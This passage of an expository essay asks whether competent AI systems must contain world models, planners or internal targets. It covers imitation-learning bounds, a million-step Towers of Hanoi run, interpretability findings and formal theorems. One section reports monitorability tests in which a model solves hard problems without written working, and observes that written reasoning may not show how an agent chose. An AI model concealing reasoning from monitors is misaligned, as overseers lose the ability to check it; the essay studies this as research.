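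Errors have more chances to do damage in a long task, but long demonstrations also make it easier to rule out policies that err. This is easiest to see if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and a researcher discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a demonstration. A candidate that errs on average once in 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of matching one 1,000-step demonstration, and only about 1 chance in 22,000 of matching ten. If the demonstrations were ten steps long, the same candidate would match all ten about 90 percent of the time.

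The table gives the resulting limits on regret relative to the demonstrator, leaving out constant factors. H is the horizon, n is the number of demonstrations, and R is the highest possible total reward. N is the number of candidate policies, and M is the number of candidate rules for a single step.

| Reward | The same rule at every step | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R, however long the task | R log N / n | HR log M / n |
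| Up to 1 for each step | H log N / n | H² log M / n |

Only the top left entry does not depend on the horizon, H. A task scored only as a success or a failure meets the condition on reward, and a neural network usually applies the same rule at every step. The policies the learner can choose from must also include the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, the dependence on H can become quadratic again.

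The result is compatible with the calculation that a policy averaging one error per 1,000 steps fails 63 percent of 1,000-step tasks if every error is fatal. But the same number of demonstrations can produce a lower error rate when the demonstrations are longer.

Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. With the walker, the copy fell short of its demonstrator by the same amount at every horizon they tried. In the Atari game, the copy did slightly better at longer horizons. The horizon also made little difference in simplified tests of text generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

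Learning a separate action for each situation is much harder. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a limit for this case that is proportional to the number of situations times H², divided by the number of demonstrations. Block's conversation machine has the same size problem. A cloned policy can handle a world with many situations only if what it learns in one carries over to others.

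### Robots and software agents that copy

Robots trained on examples can do household jobs that last for minutes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first predicts the next subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then predicts the movements. The subtask resembles a target representation because it stands for a result and guides the movements. But the model generates it by predicting what comes next, as it learned to do from the examples, and the design includes no step that scores possible results.

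The 2024 paper on π0, the company's previous model, points out that a robot trained only on high-quality demonstrations doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, because those demonstrations rarely include any. The company trained π0 first on a large, varied collection of examples and then on cleaner ones. A robot trained this way that drops a shirt can copy what a person did after dropping one, without working out why the shirt should be picked up.

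Software agents, language models that edit files and run programs, can also learn by copying. In 2025, Yang and colleagues published SWE-smith, a method for generating many programming tasks with tests that check the answers. They had a stronger model attempt such tasks, kept the attempts whose code passed the tests, and trained a smaller model to copy them. The smaller model received no reward, and it then fixed fewer than half of the bugs in a standard set.

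The tests still evaluated outcomes before the copying began. Suppose a demonstrator works carefully in half of its attempts. Careful attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent, so 75 percent of the successes are careful. A model that copies only the successes will work carefully 75 percent of the time and succeed in 50 percent of its attempts, compared with the demonstrator's 40 percent. Training has shifted the model toward the method that works better, but the model doesn't have to store a value for either method.

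If the model makes the attempts itself and then copies the successful ones, the first update follows the policy-gradient rule, with R equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. Copying filtered demonstrations is therefore not sharply distinct from learning from rewards. The choice of filter also affects how the model learns to recover from mistakes, because keeping only flawless attempts removes those in which the demonstrator made a mistake and corrected it, which a filter based on the final outcome would keep.

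Physical Intelligence used rewards more explicitly in its next robot model, π*0.6. The company trained a separate network on the robots' own attempts, including failures, to predict how well an attempt was going. It then used the predictions to label actions as better or worse than expected, and trained the policy on the labeled actions. When the robot is working, the policy receives a request for better-than-expected actions and doesn't use the separate network's predictions.

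### A million moves without an error

The longest error-free run by a system built from language models was on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests published in 2025, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more.

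Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They called the model separately for every move. Each call received instructions, the previous move and the current position of the disks, rather than a long record of earlier moves. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passed both to the next call.

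The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With two disks, for example, the small disk goes from the first peg to the second, the large disk goes from the first to the third, and then the small disk goes from the second to the third.

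This procedure is a direct policy. It depends on the previous move and the current position, and it doesn't measure how close the stack is to the third peg. It also works only for an even number of disks. With three disks, the same seven steps build the stack on the second peg, and a model that only followed the instructions would keep going to the end. The prompt states the goal of the puzzle, but the procedure doesn't use it.

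### What the vote compares

GPT-4.1-mini made mistakes in about 1 move in 1,000 when its replies were reasonably short. At that rate, its chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly would be about 1 in 10^456. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several replies at each step and accepted an answer once it was ahead of every other answer by k votes. If p is the probability that a reply is right, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, then the right answer wins the vote with probability

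1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required, k | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The researchers used a lead of three votes, and the run had no errors. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

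The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and voting helps much less if the model gets a particular position wrong every time. To reduce this problem, the program discarded replies that were very long or had the wrong format. Roughly 1 in 10 replies longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) was wrong. Long replies often contained an early error followed by repetitive reasoning.

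One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In many replies, the model got the order of the disks on one peg wrong and moved disk 13 instead. Some of these replies placed disk 13 at the bottom of the new stack and others at the top. The program counted these as two different answers, even though the move was the same, because it required both the move and the resulting position to match exactly.

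The vote is a form of search, but it selects replies by their agreement with one another, not by comparing them with the goal. Within a reply, the model often lists possible moves, rejects the illegal ones and works out the next position. It therefore predicts the immediate result of its move, but it doesn't judge whether that result helps to finish the puzzle. The program stops after a fixed number of steps without checking whether the puzzle is solved.

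The whole system comes very close to being a direct policy that makes more than a million dependent decisions. Its competence is as narrow as that of the chess table, and whoever worked out the procedure deserves most of the credit for the route. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which means finding a strategy. The experiment provides little evidence about long tasks full of unforeseen obstacles, the kind that the researcher Nate Soares links with wanting.

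In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, the researchers let the system find its own way of dividing up the task. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two easier ones, and others judged the proposals by voting on which to use. The system's success rate was 100 percent on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95 percent on pairs of six-digit numbers. Voting on different plans is much closer to outcome evaluation than counting identical replies is.

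### Evaluation in written reasoning

As of late 2026, leading AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. These agents show that language models can be competent over long horizons, but they are poor examples of competence through copying alone, because their developers also train them with rewards, for instance for writing code that passes tests.

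Many of these agents also evaluate outcomes in writing as they work. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow web page. It might write that storing old results would be quick to set up but would show customers outdated prices, and that rewriting the database query would take longer but keep the prices right. If it then rewrites the query because of this comparison, it has used forward evaluation. When it runs the tests and works on the three that still fail, it is using an error signal.

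The system as a whole does this evaluation. The network produces one token at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. Even if no single pass through the network compared two outcomes, the system could still compare them over hundreds of passes, using the text as memory. Brooks made a similar point about robots whose planning is visible only in the complete system.

Training a model only to copy could produce an agent that evaluates outcomes. People often write down their reasons for preferring one plan to another, and a model trained to predict that text may learn to weigh plans in the same way. Knowing that a policy was trained by behavior cloning therefore doesn't establish that it acts without evaluating outcomes.

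Written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how the agent chose. The agent may have settled on the query first and written the comparison afterwards. An experimenter could test this by editing the text, for instance by replacing the remark about outdated prices with a statement that prices never change. If the agent then stores the old results, the written comparison was affecting its choice. If it still rewrites the query, something else may have determined the choice.

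The network may also be evaluating outcomes when its text contains no evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of leading models by the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

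The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are, and solving a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily involve comparing outcomes. But the result shows that a model can do a lot of useful computation that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether that computation includes evaluating outcomes.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead comes from poetry. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave it a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it." Before the model wrote any of the second line, features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular ideas or words) for "rabbit"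 and "habit" were active. The second line then ended in "rabbit."

The researchers tested whether the features mattered by suppressing the one for "rabbit." The model then wrote a different line that ended in "habit." When they also activated a feature for "green," the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green," even though that word doesn't rhyme.

This is successful retargeting, as with the maze network, so the model has a target representation, at least for a short horizon. The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Two candidate words were active at once and the model used one of them, so it may have compared them. But it could simply have used the word more strongly associated with carrots. The experiment found no signal for how good the finished couplet would be.

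The finding also doesn't show what copying alone can produce, because Anthropic trained Claude by other methods as well. Copying alone would plausibly be enough. Poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and a model that guesses the rhyme early can predict the words in between more accurately.

### Signals that resemble values

Other researchers have looked for stored values and the error signals that train them. In a 2025 paper, Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, an open language model, simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in the text. Its parameters did not change, so any learning had to take place in its activations.

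In the rat's value rule, the update depends on R − V, the difference between the actual and the expected reward. For tasks with several steps, the corresponding error is

R + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a move earns nothing and leads from a state worth 2 to one worth 5, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the old state deserves a higher value than it had.

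Demircan and colleagues found features in Llama that closely tracked this error. Altering these features disrupted the model's later value estimates and its behavior, so the model seems to use them. The researchers stress that Llama had learned only to predict the next token, so a system trained to copy text can come to compute values when doing so helps predict the text.

The tasks were small, though, and they presented rewards explicitly. A model may compute values when its input looks like a record of rewards and choices, but use other methods when it repairs software or writes a letter.

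Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a simple probe to the activations of models working on reasoning problems. The probe could often predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. This information resembles an evaluation of progress. Using the probe to stop a model once it had probably reached the right answer saved computation without lowering accuracy.

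That saving also raises doubt about how the models use the signal. Without intervention, they often kept working after they had the right answer, so their activations contained information about success that did not reliably control when they stopped. Leela's network was similar, since its value output often favored the winning move when its policy output did not.

### Are language models large tables?

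A rival view is that language models succeed mostly by recall. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay, holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a task's rarity matters more for a model than for a person. In the essay's example, a good human chess player should be nearly as good at "chmess," chess with slightly altered rules, while a language model should be much worse at it than at chess.

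According to the essay, a model can handle a rare task if the task splits into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. But a longer task is more likely to contain a rare part. If each part has a 0.5 percent chance of being one the model can't do, the model completes a 10-part task about 95 percent of the time and a 200-part task about 37 percent of the time.

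These numbers fall in the same way as those for random errors, but the remedy is different. Voting removes a slip that the model makes once in 1,000 replies, but it doesn't help with a part that the model gets wrong every time, because the wrong replies will win the vote.

In a more detailed version of this view, the entries in the table are small circuits instead of stored answers. Each circuit does a useful task, such as continuing a list or detecting a missing bracket, in only a few steps of computation. The network fits a huge number of circuits into the same parameters, and the context determines which ones run. If this is right, a model might evaluate outcomes very little in any single pass. It would use the method that usually suits such a situation, and try another if that one failed.

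Such a model would be very different from Block's machine, because its circuits can be combined. A thousand circuits can form 10^15 different sequences of five. A table that lists whole conversations would need far more than a thousand entries to match this. Long chains of simple steps can also carry out essentially any computation, including a search that compares outcomes, so an agent built only from shallow circuits could still be a planner.

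*Against LLM reductionism* objects to saying that a model is "just" a lookup table or an autocomplete engine. The essay grants that these comparisons are partly true, but argues that they wrongly suggest that models rely on memorization and can't deal with anything new. It points to evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. *The Parrot is Dead* draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's research on how features combine into circuits.

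Such findings refute the claim that a language model only retrieves stored text. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it contains a large collection of circuits, because one of those circuits could implement a general algorithm for addition. The rhyme experiment is harder to reconcile with this second claim, since the model picks a rhyming word in advance and writes the line to lead up to it. But the experiment covers only one line of verse, and a circuit for rhymes might be enough to explain it.

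A transformer can carry more information from one step to the next than supporters of the view have claimed. They have also argued that a model can pass on very little because it writes only one token at a time. But when it computes a new token, it also reads activations left over from earlier ones, so part of a plan can persist without appearing in the text. The model is limited in depth, because each pass has a fixed number of layers and information from a late layer can return to an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes.

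GPT-6 Astra's results without written working suggest that the computation inside a single pass is not always shallow. Problems that take a good student 40 minutes usually need many dependent steps. The network may have learned to do more of those steps in parallel, or it may have been trained on enough similar problems to recognize a shortcut. Researchers could test this with equally difficult problems that resemble nothing in the training data. A model that relied on recall should do much worse on them, just as it should at the chess variant chmess.

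## What theorems say a widely competent system must contain

Probing and editing a network shows only what that network contains. A theorem could show that any system with a certain range of competence must contain a world model or a planner, whatever its design or training. Researchers have been trying to prove such theorems for more than fifty years.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

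Conant and Ashby prove much less than their paper's title suggests. They call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest good regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Its response is R = h(S), where S is the state and h is a deterministic function. They then count this function as a model of the system.

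Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that h can be a constant. Suppose a regulator has to keep a floor dry by opening or closing a hatch in the roof. Leaving the hatch closed in all weather works perfectly. This policy is a function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather, but nobody could use it to predict rain. The move-only chess table would also count as a model, just because it always gives the same move in the same position.

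### Agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues aim to prove a stronger result, using "world model" in its ordinary sense of information that predicts what actions do. They define an agent as a rule that maps a goal and a history of past states and actions to an action. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions, and that the probability of an action having a given result never changes.

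Goals consist of subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Each subgoal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

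The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible policy's, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. From this, Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can only set goals and watch the agent's choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state.

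### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a maze has a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 whenever the agent pushes it. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The first turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the agent to one of the alternatives. In ten pushes, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The experimenter raises k from 0 until the agent switches, then divides that k by the number of pushes to get an estimate of 3/10.

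A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. But it can't choose the worse alternative when the two chances are very different, because its failure rate would then be too high. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push takes two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first turn takes another. A goal with 25 pushes therefore has a depth of 51. For P = 0.5, the bound gives these errors:

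| Depth of goals, n | Agent as good as the best policy, δ = 0 | Agent at least half as successful, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that fails often must therefore encode an accurate model if it copes with deep enough goals. (For agents that are nearly perfect, the error shrinks faster than this bound suggests.)

Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in 1,000 pushes, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent could meet the competence requirement with almost no information about whether the door ever opens.

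The proof uses only a small family of goals like the one with the door, so competence on a limited set of simple tasks can imply that the agent has a model of the whole environment.

### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents first took 500 to 10,000 random steps to explore it. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of exploration, gave them goals of various depths, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

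For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 when the maximum depth was 10 to 0.031 when it was 200. Greater depths made no visible difference. For agents with 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because harder questions can't extract information that an agent never acquired.

The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average. However, each agent was a planner that had learned an explicit world model from exploration. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

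### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers short-sighted agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent can perform perfectly even if we cannot infer limits on any transition probability from its policy.

The proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule out this environment, and so can't rule out any value for the door's probability. More generally, a short-sighted agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

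The first theorem does not apply to a system just because it acts over a long horizon. The move-only chess table makes 549 dependent decisions, but it serves only one goal, so an experimenter could not give it the series of alternatives that the recovery procedure needs.

### Average performance and random choices

Real agents usually do well on average but badly on some tasks, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the recovery theorem for such agents by treating each goal as a bet between two alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1.

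Let m be the distance between either chance and 1/2, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse alternative. The agent's regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better alternative succeeds 80 percent of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet picks the wrong side only 4 percent of the time. If the chances are nearly equal, even a wrong choice adds little regret, so we can infer little about the agent from a low regret.

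Nayebi uses this relation to derive a limit on the average error of the recovered probabilities. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of tries grows, but another part is proportional to the agent's average regret and doesn't shrink. That part comes from the weaker assumption, since an agent that is good only on average may be very bad at every goal involving one particular door, and asking it more questions about that door won't help.

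The recovered model also leaves out what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. It gives only the probability that each action leads to each result. Suppose two doors each open half the time. They might always open on the same occasions or always on opposite ones. If the agent can try only one door at a time, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

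### Hidden states and memory

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the true state of their environment. In each test, the agent bets on whether a particular event will appear in its observations after a fixed series of actions. An agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most tests where the event's probability is far from 50%.

The bets alone don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event has a 72 percent chance and the ten lotteries have chances of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent. A perfect agent prefers the test to only the first seven of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

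Another theorem concerns memory. In one example, two ants stand on identical patches of bare salt, one with its nest to the east and the other with its nest to the west. Each must bet on whether a walk east will bring it home, and the chance is 90 percent for the first ant and 10 percent for the second. If their memories are in the same state, they must bet the same way, and their average regret is at least 44 percent whichever bet they make. A policy with lower regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two ants' histories.

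The desert ant's running totals meet this requirement. The theorem doesn't require the ant to remember its route, because histories that call for the same bets can share a memory state. The memory has to preserve only the distinctions needed for the tests. Nayebi therefore stresses that different families of tasks select for different internal structure. For example, if the tasks come from several changing regimes that call for opposite bets, the agent must keep track of which regime it is in.

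### Simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the original assumption of competence on every goal but allows random policies, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

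Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. "At most five openings in ten pushes" covers hundreds of different sequences of results, and the original framework counts each sequence as a separate alternative, but offering two alternatives is enough. For example, an experimenter can ask the agent to choose between one push that opens the door and several pushes in a row that all fail. If P = 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343 and that of four is 0.240, so a perfect agent prefers three failures to one opening but prefers one opening to four failures. From these two choices, the experimenter can already infer that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

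This version also works when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same. It is compatible with Nayebi's finding that hidden states can make recovery impossible, because the goals differ. Cifuentes defines success by the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Only the agent's first choice depends on the door's probability. After that, it can do no better than wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. If success depended on what the agent observed, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be perfect without any information about the door.

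### A table that satisfies the theorem

None of these recovery theorems shows that an agent uses its world model. Richens and colleagues say that their proof shows only that the policy encodes the model, and that it doesn't cover uses such as planning.

A table computed in advance shows how large this gap is. Suppose an engineer works out the best action in the maze with the sticky door for every state, every goal in the small family that the proof needs, and every stage of progress toward that goal, and records these actions in a table. The table is as competent on these goals as any agent could be, so an experimenter can recover the door's probability from it. But a program that reads the table never predicts whether the door will open or compares the two alternatives, because the engineer did both beforehand.

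The table contains a world model in the sense that someone could extract one. Extracting it takes a separate procedure that sets many goals and compares the answers, and the program does not run this procedure. The chess table that stores only moves contains the distances to mate in the same sense.

The same is true of Nayebi's bets. Low regret shows that an agent's memory contains enough information to choose the right side, and a stored list of right answers would meet that requirement. The theorems derive predictive information and memory from competence, but not outcome evaluation. They also give the agent its goal as an input, so they can't show that a competent system must form its own goal.

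### Altair's agent structure problem

Garrabrant's conjecture, that agent-like behavior requires agent-like architecture somewhere, would close this gap if someone could make it precise and prove it. In 2024 Alex Altair proposed a framework for doing so, called the "agent structure problem." Altair's working definition of an agent is close to Garrabrant's, but has a representation of values in place of a single goal. A system that met this definition would be using forward evaluation.

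The framework works like a filter:

1. Take a large class of policies and a varied class of environments.
2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps.
3. Discard any policy whose performance is more than δ below the ideal.
4. Discard any policy whose description is longer than n.

Each remaining policy has some degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Under the hoped-for theorem, this degree would be at least 1 − ε(t, δ, n), where ε shrinks toward 0 as the policies run longer and the performance requirement gets stricter.

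The limit on length rules out lookup tables. If each observation is a single 0 or 1, a table with a row for every sequence of 20 observations needs more than a million rows. The environments have to vary because otherwise a simple rule may be good enough. If they were all mazes without loops, a wall follower would pass the filter.

Altair didn't present this as a conjecture, because several of its terms, including the degree of agent structure, were still undefined. A disproof would interest Altair as much as a proof. The disproof would mean that some policy with no agent structure performs well across a wide range of environments.

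### Why robust policies need loops

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a small result of the kind Altair was looking for. It excludes lookup tables by making the environment grow, rather than limiting the policy's length.

The environment gains new states in layers, and each layer brings new starting points and may bring new goals. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of starting point and goal. A lookup table has a finite number of entries and a default action for everything else. Since every input includes the starting point and the goal, the entries can cover only a finite number of combinations. For every other combination, the policy takes the default action at every step.

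A lookup table can therefore outperform its default action by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes. A table that defaults to going north will keep improving if always going north succeeds in more and more cases. But a policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant action can't be a lookup table.

The second half of the proof treats policies as finite automata. An automaton of this kind has a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and gives the action that belongs to the state where it ends up. If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the automaton would be equivalent to a table with that action as its default. A more robust policy must therefore have at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each. Because the number of internal states is finite, long inputs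 must take the automaton through some states repeatedly, so it contains loops that lead to at least two different actions. (A table's automaton also has a loop, but only in its default state.)

This structure follows from performance alone, but there is very little of it. Even an automaton that goes left after an even number of symbols and right after an odd number has it. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* acknowledges that such loops are far from agent structure. They let a policy treat many inputs alike, as the one-line cart controller does, without predicting or scoring anything.

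### When the world model is smaller than the policy

A limit on a system's size might force it to plan if its world model were much smaller than any good policy. The system could then store the model but not the policy, so it would have to work out its actions as it went along.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an environment like this. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit after the point drops off and the rest shift one place left. The agent can leave the result alone or add a 1 in place H, where H measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It earns about one point whenever the first digit is 1. The best policy adds a 1 whenever the digit arriving in place H is a 0, so that a 1 eventually reaches the front.

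The graph of each action's effect on the state has at most three straight pieces. The best policy alternates between the two actions as the state increases, and its graph has 2^(H+1) pieces, or more than two million for H = 20. Any policy that earns at least 92 percent of the best possible reward also needs exponentially many pieces, so a neural network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent it. Each step of look-ahead planning halves the number of pieces that the system has to store.

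Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments to see whether such gaps arise by chance. Each action's graph had at most four pieces, but the best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 percent of the environments. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of environments. In one environment, a network that learned values did not come close to the best reward even with 16,384 units in its hidden layer. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model brought the reward close to the best.

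However, the size of the policy in the binary example depends on how one measures it. A short program could read digit H + 1 of the state and add a 1 if that digit is 0. This program would be a direct policy that plays perfectly and is about as small as the world model. The example shows that shallow networks are bad at representing this rule, but it doesn't show that a small system has to plan.

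Dong and colleagues also looked for the gap in realistic simulated tasks, such as controlling a humanoid body or turning a cube in a robot hand, and found no task whose best values were too complex for a large enough network. They note that the gap can also be reversed, since a full world model will be far larger than a good policy if part of the environment behaves in a very complicated way but has no effect on rewards.

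### When the policy is simpler than the values

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) measures complexity by how hard a function is to compute, which avoids the problem with counting straight pieces. It compares the complexity of the world model, the best policy and the best values in two families of constructed tasks.

| Task | World model | Best policy | Best values |
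|---|---|---|---|
| Make a logical formula true | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find the output of a circuit | Easy | Easy | P-complete |

"Easy" means that a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates can do it.

In the first task, the agent receives a formula with n variables. It can give up at once for half a point, or set the variables one by one and earn a full point if the formula is true at the end. Predicting the effect of setting one variable is trivial, but the best first action depends on whether any combination of settings makes the formula true. No known method can always determine this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

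In the second task, the agent receives a circuit of logic gates and chooses which gate to compute next. It succeeds if the final output is 1. The best policy is to keep computing any gate whose inputs are ready. The value of the starting position depends on the final output, so a system can't determine it without doing the equivalent of the whole computation. Under standard assumptions, no network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of units can represent these values, although some can represent the policy.

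The circuit task shows that a perfect policy can be much simpler than the values it maximizes, so a system doesn't need to contain those values to perform perfectly. Feng and Zhong suggest that models may generally be easiest to represent, policies harder, and values hardest, but they prove this order only for the tasks they constructed.

In the formula task, planning has the advantage of needing very little memory. A planner can try one combination of settings after another and store only whether any has worked, so a limit on memory can favor a system that searches. But there are 2^n combinations, so the search may take an extremely long time, and if time is limited, there may be no system of any kind that performs perfectly.

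### Chess on larger boards

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended chess to boards of any size, leaving out the fifty-move rule, and proved that deciding who can win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. So no polynomial-time program can answer the question for every board, and this limit doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

In generalized chess, which extends the game to boards of any size, deciding which side can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case. A perfect player would sometimes have to decide this, because some positions offer a choice between a safe draw and a complicated line of play, and the right move depends on who wins the complicated line. So no polynomial-time program plays generalized chess perfectly on every board size.

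The result doesn't apply to the ordinary board, where a large enough table could in principle hold a perfect move for every position. It also gives no reason to prefer planners to direct policies, because a network that used a fixed amount of computation per move and a search program with a polynomial time limit would both make mistakes on some sufficiently large boards.

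## Whether a target must be represented inside the system

The world-model theorems give the agent its goal as an input, so they leave open whether a competent system must contain a representation of what it is pursuing. A short argument holds that it must:

1. A competent system corrects for many disturbances.
2. Its corrections converge on one outcome.
3. So something inside the system must stand for that outcome.

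*Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* gives the example of a thermostat that controls a radiator and an air conditioner. To choose between them, the thermostat needs information about the target temperature as well as the room's temperature. *High Level Interpretability* argues more generally that without information about the target outcome, an agent couldn't tell which actions lead to it.

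### Where the argument fails

Competent systems correct for some disturbances and not for others. The mud wasps Smith studied rebuilt broken funnels but did not adjust when the ground rose around a half-built curve. The instructions a language model followed for a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi would put the stack on the wrong peg if the number of disks were odd.

Corrections also tend to lead to several outcomes at once. A walker that always finds its way back to the gate also reaches the daylight beyond it, so either could be the target.

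Even if there were only one candidate target, the system might not represent it. The wall follower gets out by the same rule wherever the gate is in the outer wall, so it doesn't need information about the gate's position. It can't contain any either, because moving the gate changes nothing inside the wall follower.

If two targets call for different actions in situations that look the same, two systems that reliably reach those targets must differ somewhere inside. But the difference need not be a separate part that stores the target. Suppose a thermostat stores a table with an entry for each whole degree: "heat" up to 19, "do nothing" at 20 and "cool" from 21. It keeps the room at 20 degrees, and anyone who reads the table can work out the target from where the entries change. But no single number sets the target, so to raise it to 22, an engineer has to rewrite the entries for 20, 21 and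 22.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that a system "has a target" can mean any of three things:

- **Inferable:** an observer can work out the target from the system's behavior.
- **Readable:** a researcher can find the target in the system's internal states.
- **Editable:** the target is a separate part, and changing it redirects the system.

The thermostat with the table has a readable target, but not an editable one in this sense. A thermostat with a dial has both.

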